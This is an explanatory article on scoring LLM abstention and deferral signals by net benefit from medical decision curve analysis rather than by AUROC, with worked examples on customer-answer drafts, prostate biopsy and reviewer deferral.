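# Judging AI Abstention and Deferral Signals by Net Benefit Instead of AUROC

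## What are abstention and deferral signals, and how are they usually scored?

An abstention or deferral signal is a number that accompanies an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output and helps someone decide whether to trust it. If the signal suggests an error, the system can abstain by giving no answer, or defer by handing the decision to a person or another system. Researchers have proposed many such signals for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They usually compare these signals by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a signal ranks wrong outputs above right ones. AUROC does not account for how often the system errs in use or for the consequences of missed errors and needless checks. Clinical researchers had the same problem with evaluating their prediction models and addressed it with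 net benefit, a measure that includes both factors.

Suppose a company's assistant drafts answers to 1,000 customer questions, and 100 of the drafts are wrong, but nobody knows which. For each draft, the company has three options: send it, withhold it and tell the customer that no answer is available, or hand the question to an employee. Sending every draft would give customers 100 wrong answers, and handing over every question would make the assistant pointless. A signal is worth having if it helps the company identify which drafts are likely to be wrong, so that it can withhold those or hand their questions to an employee.

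### Where the signals come from

An LLM builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The simplest signals add up or average the logarithms of those probabilities. Agreement signals compare several sampled answers to the same question, and the more the answers differ in meaning, the higher the uncertainty. Stated confidence comes from asking the model for a percentage. A variant called P(True) is the probability that the model puts on "true" when a prompt asks whether its own answer is correct. Some researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes text. A second model can also read the question and the answer and judge the answer.

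These signals differ in how much computation and what access they require. Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, but a company that uses a model only through its public interface may not be able to see them. Measuring agreement requires only the model's text, but the model has to generate the answer many times.

No kind of signal is best everywhere. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) compares a wide range of signals on four LLMs and nine datasets, and notes that the same signal can behave differently across models and subjects. A classifier trained on the combined scores had a higher AUROC than the best individual signal in 30 of 32 settings. Developers therefore have to choose among signals and need a measure to compare them.

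### The four outcomes of flagging

To flag an output is to mark it for review because the signal suggests an error. "Positive" in this vocabulary means that the answer is wrong, which takes some getting used to. Say the company flags 160 of its 1,000 drafts:

| | Draft is wrong | Draft is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Not flagged | 30 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

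Sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts that the signal catches, here 70 of 100, or 70 percent. The false positive rate is the share of right drafts that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. The base rate, written π, is the share of all drafts that are wrong, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.

The base rate matters a good deal to the employee. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong and the other two rates stayed the same, the company would flag 106 drafts, seven of which would contain an error. Real base rates vary at least this much in relative terms across tasks and models, and can vary widely even within one benchmark. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM responses that should be based on supplied documents, GPT-4 wrote unsupported content in 9.3 percent of its responses and weaker models did so in more than half.

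### The ROC curve and AUROC

Sensitivity and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, the score at which the company starts to flag. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

Ten scored answers are enough to draw an ROC curve. In the table below, a higher score means more doubt, and four of the ten answers are wrong. Each row shows the result of flagging that answer and all those above it.

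| Uncertainty score | Answer | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | wrong | 1/4 | 0/6 |
| 0.85 | right | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 0.55 | right | 3/4 | 2/6 |
| 0.40 | right | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.35 | wrong | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.20 | right | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 0.10 | right | 4/4 | 5/6 |
| 0.05 | right | 4/4 | 6/6 |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the company flags nothing. It moves up a step for each wrong answer flagged and right a step for each correct one. With a perfect signal, the curve would climb all the way to the top before moving right, so the area under it would be 1. With a random signal, the curve follows the diagonal on average, which gives an area of 0.5.

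Counting pairs is an easier way to get the area than measuring it. Pairing each of the four wrong answers with each of the six right ones makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.95 scores higher than all six right ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than five each, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 0.79. (A tie would count as half a pair.) AUROC is thus the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. This ability to separate wrong answers from right ones is called discrimination.

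AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all ten leaves it at 0.79. Replacing each right answer with ten copies of itself lowers the base rate from 40 percent to about 6, but AUROC stays at 0.79 because the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs both grow tenfold.

Someone must mark every answer right or wrong before the count can be made, and marking free text requires judgement. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared the usual automatic graders, from word-overlap scores to LLM judges, and found that they disagreed enough to change the signals' ranking. When the researchers chose the grader that most favoured perplexity, a token-probability signal, it ranked among the top three methods in 44 percent of cases, up from about 12 percent.

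### Calibration error and the risk-coverage curve

Scores read as probabilities of error are calibrated if they match the observed error rates, so that 80 percent of the answers scored 0.80 are wrong. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts outputs into bands by score, takes the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of errors, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration by this measure. If the answers in the table are split into two bands at 0.5, the upper five have an average score of 0.77 and an error rate of 0.60, while the lower five have an average score of 0.22 and an error rate of 0.20. The gaps are 0.17 and 0.02, so ECE is 0.095. Halving the scores, which left AUROC unchanged, raises ECE to about 0.15.

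A model can do badly on ECE and much better on AUROC. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra state the probability that it could settle each of a set of open conjectures in geometric analysis, and then had it try. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled only nine, or 10.3 percent. ECE was 0.513, almost the entire gap between those two figures, because the model was overconfident in every probability band. Yet AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were so few successes, but the ranking would have helped a mathematician decide where to start.

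Conversely, a signal can be perfectly calibrated and still not help pick out errors. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, describe a model that is right half the time and a signal that reads 0.5 on every answer. The signal's ECE is a perfect 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The risk-coverage curve reflects the decision to abstain more directly. Coverage is the share of answers the system gives rather than withholds, and selective risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong. In the table, giving only the three least doubtful answers yields 30 percent coverage and no errors. Giving five yields 50 percent coverage and a risk of 0.20, and giving all ten raises the risk to the base rate of 0.40. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, about 0.20 here, and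 lower is better.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the most common measure across thresholds in research on classifiers that may decline to answer, according to Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They object to it because selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted answers, so a single confident mistake weighs heavily at low coverage, when the system has accepted few answers. Their alternative divides by all answers, accepted or not, and it changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

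AURC and its relatives also depend on the system's underlying accuracy. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, tested five signals on models that answer questions about sound recordings. They reported AUROC and the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, a mirror image of AURC in which higher is better. Audio Flamingo 3 was right 18 percent of the time on a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.89 and an area of 0.40. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B was right 89 percent of the time on a benchmark of hallucinated sounds, where P(True) had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than chance, but an area of 0.93. The gap between the two areas reflects the models' accuracy far more than the signal's quality.

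### Which measures researchers report

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count of metric use in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They collected 2,610 papers from the 2024 conferences of ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, an LLM from Anthropic, to identify from the text which papers involved a binary classifier (one that sorts cases into two classes) and to list the metrics. They then used a more powerful model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the papers Haiku had identified, and spot-checked a handful themselves.

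Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, was the most commonly reported metric at ICML (55.8 percent of the relevant papers) and FAccT (61.3 percent), with AUROC second at both. At CHIL, 78.8 percent of the papers reported AUROC and 33.6 percent accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC but depends on the base rate, appeared in 27.7 percent of papers at CHIL, 8.7 percent at ICML and 2.9 percent at FAccT. Few papers reported metrics for the stated probabilities themselves. The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, appeared in less than 15 percent of papers at each venue, and log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more harshly, in less than 5 percent.

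The human check was limited, but it found the reporting of accuracy and AUROC to be good. The low figure for the Brier score is more doubtful, because one step of the prompt asks the model to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but neither is on the list of metric names allowed in the model's summary, as printed in the appendix. The prompt doesn't mention ECE or AURC. The survey also covers all kinds of classifiers, and signals about an AI system's own errors are only a small part of that field.

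*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues published uncertainty methods and how their developers evaluated them. It lists ranking measures, the group that includes AUROC, for all but three of the thirty-odd methods that rely on agreement among samples. Calibration is the more common test for methods that estimate uncertainty in the model's parameters. Ielanskyi and colleagues identify AUROC as the most common rank measure for generated text.

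Two studies from 2026 used AUROC to score these signals. Ye and colleagues call it the "most appropriate metric" for evaluating signals on function calls, the commands an LLM uses to operate other software. A mistake in these calls can move money or delete data. Averaged over eight LLMs on their combined set of answerable tasks, summed token log-probabilities scored 0.76, semantic entropy (an agreement signal that groups samples by meaning) 0.72, P(True) 0.68 and output length 0.61. Rathmayr and colleagues chose AUROC because it needs no threshold and can therefore compare methods whose scores are on different scales. Their probe, which reads the activations of a model that did not write the response, scored 0.879 to 0.894 with four different models. Prompting the same four models to act as judges gave 0.418 to 0.728.

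A difference as large as that last one probably settles which signal to use, but smaller ones may not. The best probe of Rathmayr and colleagues beat an existing detector on AUROC, 0.894 to 0.864. At the default threshold of 0.5, however, it lost by 0.763 to 0.792 on F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. In the function-calling study, a version of semantic entropy adapted to code had a lower AUROC than the summed log-probabilities, 0.74 to 0.76, but the system gained more when it used semantic entropy to choose the most doubtful 30 percent of its calls and withheld them. Ye and colleagues point out that the number of calls to withhold depends on how much worse it is to execute a wrong call than to abstain, which varies by application.

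## How does medicine measure the net benefit of a prediction?

Doctors who use prediction models face much the same trade-off as a company deciding which function calls to withhold. When a model estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer, his doctor has to decide whether the risk is high enough for a biopsy, in which a surgeon removes tissue samples for examination. A biopsy is painful and can cause a serious infection, but missing a cancer may be much worse. Net benefit puts both mistakes on one scale by counting the cancers found and subtracting the unnecessary biopsies, weighted by how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

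Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating net benefit over a range of weights and plotting the results. They first applied this to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate. Medical researchers have since used the method for many other conditions.

### What accuracy measures leave out

Suppose a new test has a specificity 10 percentage points higher than the old one, so it clears more healthy people, but a sensitivity 5 points lower, so it misses more cases. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) use a case like this in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* to show the limits of accuracy measures. A hospital can't choose between the tests from these two figures alone, because the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat a healthy person. AUROC doesn't account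 for that difference either, so it can't show whether doctors should use a model.

A full decision analysis can answer the question. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each choice, assigns each a probability and a value, and picks the choice with the highest expected value. But the inputs are hard to get. Researchers who test a model usually have its prediction for each patient and the patient's true outcome, which is all they need to calculate sensitivity or AUROC. A decision analyst would also need data on the costs and harms of biopsy and on what happens to men whose cancer goes undetected. The mathematics can also be hard to explain to doctors, and the method works poorly with models that give a continuous probability instead of a positive or negative result. Vickers and colleagues suggest that these difficulties may be why papers on accuracy far outnumber decision analyses.

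### The threshold probability

Vickers and Elkin replaced most of those inputs with a single number, the threshold probability p_t, which is the lowest risk at which a patient would choose treatment. "Treatment" can mean any intervention, including a biopsy or closer monitoring.

The threshold is informative because it reveals how a patient weighs the two mistakes. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the algebra. Let B be the benefit of a biopsy to a man who has cancer, compared with leaving the cancer undetected, and let H be the harm of a biopsy to a man who does not have it. If his probability of cancer is p, the expected value of the biopsy is

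pB − (1 − p)H

and he should have it if this is above zero. At the threshold he is indifferent, so the two terms are equal:

p_t × B = (1 − p_t) × H, and therefore H/B = p_t/(1 − p_t)

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. Suppose a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4, so B is four times H. Since B is also what he loses if his doctor misses the cancer, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. He doesn't have to put a value on either harm, because only their ratio matters.

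Thresholds differ between patients. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a man with school-age children who above all wants doctors to find any lethal cancer while they can still cure it. His threshold would be low, while an older man whose doctor doubts the value of early detection would have a higher one.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1 percent of patients. For someone with a 10 percent risk, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so 10 percent is the threshold. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5 percent.

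### From the threshold to net benefit

Now suppose that doctors biopsy every man whose predicted risk is at least p_t, and that the hospital has room for all of them. Among n men, this rule produces TP true positives, who have cancer and get a biopsy, and FP false positives, who get a biopsy they did not need. The total value of the rule is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n gives the value per man. Dividing by B as well leaves only the ratio H/B, which is the odds at the threshold:

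Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p_t/(1 − p_t)

The threshold therefore determines both who gets a biopsy and how heavily each false positive counts.

The unit of net benefit is true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 20 percent, four unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found, so finding 12 cancers per 100 men with 20 unnecessary biopsies gives the same net benefit. Vickers and colleagues liken the odds at the threshold, here 1 to 4, to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to work out the profit when buying in euros and selling in dollars.

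The formula accounts for missed cancers without a separate term, because the number of men with cancer is fixed and each missed cancer means one fewer true positive. Rousson and Zumbrunn also derived a version for untreated patients, which subtracts the weighted false negatives from the true negatives. At any given threshold, the same model scores higher in both versions, although the gap between two models can look larger in one than in the other.

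The formula is enough to choose between the old and new tests. If 26 percent of patients have the disease, the new test finds 1.3 fewer cases per 100 patients and causes 7.4 fewer false positives, so it is better at any threshold above about 15 percent and worse below that. If only 10 percent have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the new test finds 0.5 fewer cases per 100 patients and causes 9 fewer false positives, so it is better at any threshold above about 5 percent.

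### A decision curve for prostate biopsy

The main example in the 2008 paper comes from 740 men who had never been screened for prostate cancer. All had a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood, and their doctors had recommended a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 192 of them, or 26 percent. To see whether a statistical model could pick out the men who needed a biopsy, Vickers and colleagues fitted one that used total PSA, the share of PSA circulating freely in the blood, age and the result of a physical examination.

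Drawing the decision curve takes six steps:

1. Choose a threshold probability.
2. Count a man as positive if the model puts his risk at or above the threshold.
3. Count the true positives and false positives.
4. Calculate net benefit.
5. Do the same for other thresholds across a range.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for any other models, and for the policy of treating everyone.

A model is only worth using if it improves on what doctors could do without it. They could biopsy all the men ("treat all") or none of them ("treat none"). Biopsying no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always zero. Biopsying everyone finds all 192 cancers but also leads to 548 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 20 percent, each unnecessary biopsy offsets a quarter of a detected cancer, so the 548 offset 137 of the 192. Dividing the remaining 55 by the 740 men gives a net benefit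 of 0.074.

The table compares the three policies at four thresholds. The model's figures come from Vickers and colleagues, and the figures for biopsying everyone follow from the formula.

| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one | Use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.129 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 25% | 0.013 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 35% | −0.139 | 0 | 0.094 |
| 60% | −0.851 | 0 | 0.055 |

At a threshold of 25 percent, using the model instead of biopsying everyone is worth about 10 extra cancers found per 100 men, with no increase in unnecessary biopsies. Since no model can find more cancers than biopsying everyone does, the gain is actually in biopsies avoided. Dividing the difference in net benefit by the odds at the threshold expresses it as about 31 fewer unnecessary biopsies per 100 men, with no additional missed cancers. The 2019 guide recommends reporting the benefit this way where doctors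 currently treat everyone.

On the full curve, the model has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10 percent, and a higher net benefit than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90 percent. Vickers and colleagues consider only thresholds from 10 to 40 percent plausible. They reason that a very cautious man might want a biopsy at a 10 percent risk, but that few men would require a 50 percent risk, which would mean considering an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. The model is the best option throughout the plausible range.

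The range of thresholds is a matter of judgement and depends on what the model predicts. The 2019 guide uses the example of a hypothetical model for high-grade prostate cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. The curve stops at 20 percent because Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy.

The 2008 figures come from testing the model on the same men whose data were used to fit it, which tends to make a model look better than it is. Vickers and colleagues measured this bias by refitting the model on small random samples. At the 25 percent threshold, the average net benefit without correction was 0.122 in samples with 100 cancers and 0.130 in samples with only 20, compared with 0.117 in the full data. The bias is small compared with the model's advantage over biopsying everyone at that threshold, but it could change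 the result of a closer comparison.

### How large a difference matters

In classical decision theory, the policy with the highest net benefit at a patient's threshold is best, however small its lead. This ignores the burden of using the model, and a doctor might reasonably disregard a tiny gain if the model needs an extra blood test. Vickers and Elkin proposed asking how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 100, the burden of testing each patient equals one hundredth of a true positive, and the analyst subtracts 0.01 from the model's net benefit.

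When the curves cross within the plausible range, the model is better for some patients and worse for others. The usual conclusion is that its benefit is unproven, or that doctors should use it only where they can assume a narrower range of preferences.

A model with a high AUROC can have only slightly more net benefit than treating everyone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women awaiting surgery. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a malignant tumour, and a more conservative operation. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10 percent, it classified 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 did not. Each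 false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive at that threshold, so the model's net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving all 894 women advanced surgery.

The lead is only 0.014 because operating extensively on everyone is already a fairly good policy here. Almost half the women had a malignant tumour, and at a 10 percent threshold it takes nine unnecessary operations to offset one correct one. The same difference is equivalent to 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, which sounds much larger. Readers of a decision curve need to check the unit before they call a gain small.

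### Two common misreadings

Some researchers find the highest point on a decision curve and recommend the threshold at that point. The 2019 guide calls this a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". The threshold expresses how a patient or doctor weighs false positives against false negatives, so they have to choose it before using the curve to see which policy is best at that threshold.

Choosing the threshold with the highest net benefit also gives absurd results. As the threshold approaches zero, so does the weight on false positives, and the net benefit of treating everyone rises towards the share of patients who have the disease, the highest value any policy can reach. In the prostate data, a researcher who kept lowering the threshold to raise net benefit would go from 35 percent to 25, then to 15, and end up recommending a biopsy for everyone.

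*Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* (Ristori, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake. It defines the optimal operating threshold as the one with the highest net benefit. For detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that threshold was 0.51 in the patients used for development. Taken as a preference, a threshold of 0.51 means that treating a patient without sepsis is slightly worse than missing a patient who has it, which is hard to defend for a condition that kills so many.

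The reported maximum of 0.295 is also doubtful. The model's lead over the better default was 0.174 at that threshold, which implies that about 57 percent of the patients had sepsis. Treating everyone would then have a net benefit of about 0.52 at a threshold of 10 percent. Ristori and colleagues report that the model beat both defaults at every threshold they evaluated, so 0.295 can only be the maximum if they left out the low thresholds, which most doctors probably prefer.

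Choosing a threshold by accuracy causes a similar problem. Rousson and Zumbrunn used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study to build a model that predicts death from coronary heart disease. They fixed the cutoff at 0.306, which maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The resulting yes-or-no test was useful for anyone whose own threshold was close to 0.306, but further away its net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

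The other misreading is to judge a model over thresholds that nobody would use. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model* concerns patients with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The model beat both defaults at thresholds from about 0.06 to 0.90, and the paper takes this as evidence of clinical utility throughout that range. But a threshold of 0.90 implies that an unnecessary intervention is nine times as bad as a missed case. A wide range can make a model look robust even when most of the range is irrelevant to the decision. If doctors' thresholds lie between 0.05 and 0.15, a model that beats the defaults only from 0.20 to 0.90 doesn't help them and may do harm.

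Restricting the plot to plausible thresholds avoids the problem. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* limits its decision curve to thresholds between 1 and 30 percent, the range its authors consider plausible for programmes to prevent readmission. For ADNEX, the range is 5 to 40 percent, based on discussions with clinicians in several countries.

Most researchers may interpret their decision curves correctly. Capogrosso (2019), in *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors*, found a correct interpretation in 92 percent of the studies examined, and 81 percent clearly stated the clinical decision at issue. The studies were less clear about overfitting, which is a problem when a model is tested on the data that shaped it. Among studies that corrected their model's results for overfitting, 61 percent did not make clear whether they also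 corrected the decision curve.

### What guidelines recommend and what researchers report

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models and recommend that researchers report four things:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed rates
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition

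The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, has the same list.

AUROC is on the list because net benefit does not replace it. Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who call AUROC misleading when a disease is rare. They say it measures discrimination well and was never meant to reflect the harm from mistakes. A low AUROC suggests that developers should look for better predictors, and a poor calibration plot shows that the probabilities need adjusting. Neither can show that doctors should use the model, and there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

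Van Calster and colleagues are much more critical of measures that mix the two purposes. F1 is the only one of the 32 to fail both of their tests. It ignores true negatives, so it includes an unstated judgement about how much each kind of error matters. It is also improper at most thresholds, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than one with the true probabilities. Accuracy is improper too, except at a threshold of 0.5. Recalibrating ADNEX, which had been underestimating the risk of cancer, improved its probabilities but made most of the improper measures worse.

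*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) also provides journals and researchers with a 27-item reporting checklist for models built with either traditional statistics or machine learning. Under the checklist, researchers should specify and justify every measure they used, such as discrimination, calibration or clinical utility. Those who develop a model that classifies patients should also explain how they chose the thresholds. But Collins and colleagues state that the checklist covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study that reports only AUROC and justifies that choice could therefore comply.

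Many papers now use decision curves. A PubMed search cited in the 2019 guide found 95 papers on decision curve analysis from 2017. By 2022, according to *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis*, more than 1,500 papers used the phrase in their abstracts. But researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, and in some fields very few studies report a decision curve. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* found decision curves in three of 26 studies. *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* covers 33 models, all with a reported measure of discrimination, and found a decision curve for only one tool. *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, a review of models that predict which patients will interrupt HIV treatment, found none. These fields are narrow and may not be typical of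 medicine as a whole.

Net benefit is also seldom reported in heart surgery, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes one large exception, a comparison of machine learning with EuroSCORE II, an established risk score, in more than 220,000 adults. The best machine learning models had an AUROC of about 0.83 for death in hospital, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. Decision curves also favoured some of the machine learning models, but the researchers who ran the comparison judged the clinical impact to be modest.

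## How does net benefit apply when an AI system answers, abstains or defers?

Net benefit applies to AI outputs with little change. The basic rule for accepting or withholding an output comes from character recognition research that predates the decision curve by about fifty years.

### Chow's rule

A character-recognition system sometimes does better to reject a character than to guess. Chow's 1957 paper assigned one loss to accepted errors and another to rejections, as Estienne, Ernst and colleagues recount in *ECUASn* (2026). Chow's rule is to reject an output when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites a 1970 paper by Chow for the rule's optimality.

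Suppose the loss is 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct answer and γ for a rejection. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore accept the answer when 1 − p is at most γ, which means when p is at least the acceptance threshold t = 1 − γ. If the loss for a rejection is a tenth of the loss for an accepted error, t is 0.90.

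The average cost per question follows from coverage and selective risk:

Average cost = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × γ

A risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of coverage and risk a system can reach, but choosing among them requires γ, the loss from a rejection. In the ROC example, four of the ten scored answers were wrong. If γ is 0.25, the average loss is lowest, at 0.175, when the system gives only the three least doubtful answers, compared with 0.40 when it gives all ten. If γ is 0.45, giving six answers produces a lower average loss than giving three.

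### The utility of answering or abstaining

Chow's costs become a score if abstaining earns 0 points and a correct answer earns 1. Subtracting each cost from γ and dividing by γ does this, and a wrong answer then earns −(1 − γ)/γ. Since γ is 1 − t, the three values are:

- 1 for a correct answer
- −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer
- 0 for abstaining

In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) start from the same utility and average it over all thresholds. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is zero when p equals t and positive when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a system that is right nine times in ten scores zero on average.

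Averaging the score over n questions gives:

Net benefit of accepting = right answers accepted/n − wrong answers accepted/n × t/(1 − t)

This is the clinical formula with "correct" as the event and accepting the answer as the treatment. For the company, sending a correct answer corresponds to finding a cancer, and sending a wrong answer corresponds to doing an unnecessary biopsy.

### Accepting answers and flagging errors

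The company could also treat errors as the event and ask how much it gains by flagging them. The two approaches agree. Flagging rather than sending everything stops the wrong drafts that the signal catches (TP), each of which would have lost t/(1 − t) points, and gives up the right drafts that it flags (FP), each worth one point:

Gain = TP/n × t/(1 − t) − FP/n = t/(1 − t) × [TP/n − FP/n × (1 − t)/t]

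The part in brackets is the net benefit of flagging at a review threshold of p_t = 1 − t, because the odds at 1 − t are (1 − t)/t. The gain over accepting everything is therefore t/(1 − t) times this net benefit.

The company with 1,000 drafts can serve as a check. It flagged 160 drafts, of which 70 were wrong and 90 were right. Of the 840 left to send, 810 were right and 30 were wrong. The table assumes the company withholds the same 160 drafts at each threshold.

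| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost per wrong draft sent | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Net benefit of sending all 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Net benefit of sending the 840 unflagged | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Gain from flagging | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Review threshold, p_t | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Net benefit of flagging at p_t | −0.02 | 0.0475 | 0.06 |
| The same, times t/(1 − t) | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

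At t = 0.5, the flags do slight harm, because the company loses 90 correct drafts to stop 70 wrong ones and gives each draft equal weight. At t = 0.9, the same flags are very beneficial.

The net benefit of accepting corresponds to the version that Rousson and Zumbrunn derived for untreated patients, so the same signal scores highest on it and on the net benefit of flagging. But the units differ. The 0.0475 in the table is errors caught per draft and the 0.19 is correct answers per draft, so a reader comparing results from two papers needs to know which event each paper used.

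The agreement also depends on comparing signals for the same set of outputs. Suppose one model is wrong 10 percent of the time, another is wrong 40 percent of the time, and both have a perfect signal. The net benefit of flagging is 0.10 for the first model and 0.40 for the second, because the second makes more errors to catch. The net benefit of accepting is 0.90 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so the more accurate model ranks higher. Comparisons of whole systems, not just signals, should therefore use the net benefit of accepting.

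### Deferring to a reviewer

If the company defers a question instead of abstaining, the result depends on how good the employee is and how much the review costs. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one cost L. The reviewer is right with probability h, and a review costs r. The expected values are:

- Accept: p − (1 − p) × L
- Defer: h − (1 − h) × L − r

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the rule. The company should accept when

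p ≥ h − r/(1 + L)

With L = 9, h = 0.95 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If reviews were free, the threshold would rise to 0.95, because the company should then accept only answers that are at least as likely to be right as the reviewer's. The rule also assumes enough reviewers to take every case below the threshold.

In this example, deferring happens to have an expected value of zero, the same as abstaining, so the deferral threshold equals the abstention threshold. With a worse reviewer, at h = 0.80, the formula gives a deferral threshold of 0.75, but each deferral loses 1.5 points on average, so the company would do better to abstain. When all three options are open, it should accept the AI's answer if p is at least as high as both thresholds, h − r/(1 + L) and L/(1 + L). Otherwise, it should defer if the expected value of deferring is positive and abstain if it is not.

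### Why the deferred cases have to count

The formula treats h as a constant, but reviewers are usually better at some cases than at others. Questions that confuse the assistant may well confuse the employee too. This matters when the company compares signals, because two signals can send reviewers different kinds of cases. Suppose signal A catches more errors than signal B, but mostly flags obscure questions that employees also find hard. As before, L is 9 and r is 0.5.

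| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 70 | 60 |
| Right drafts flagged | 90 | 100 |
| Reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases | 80% | 95% |
| Average value if the company withholds flagged drafts | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Average value if it defers them | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Signal A has higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate, so it would score better on any measure that includes only the system's own errors, but Signal B is better once the reviewer's mistakes are included.

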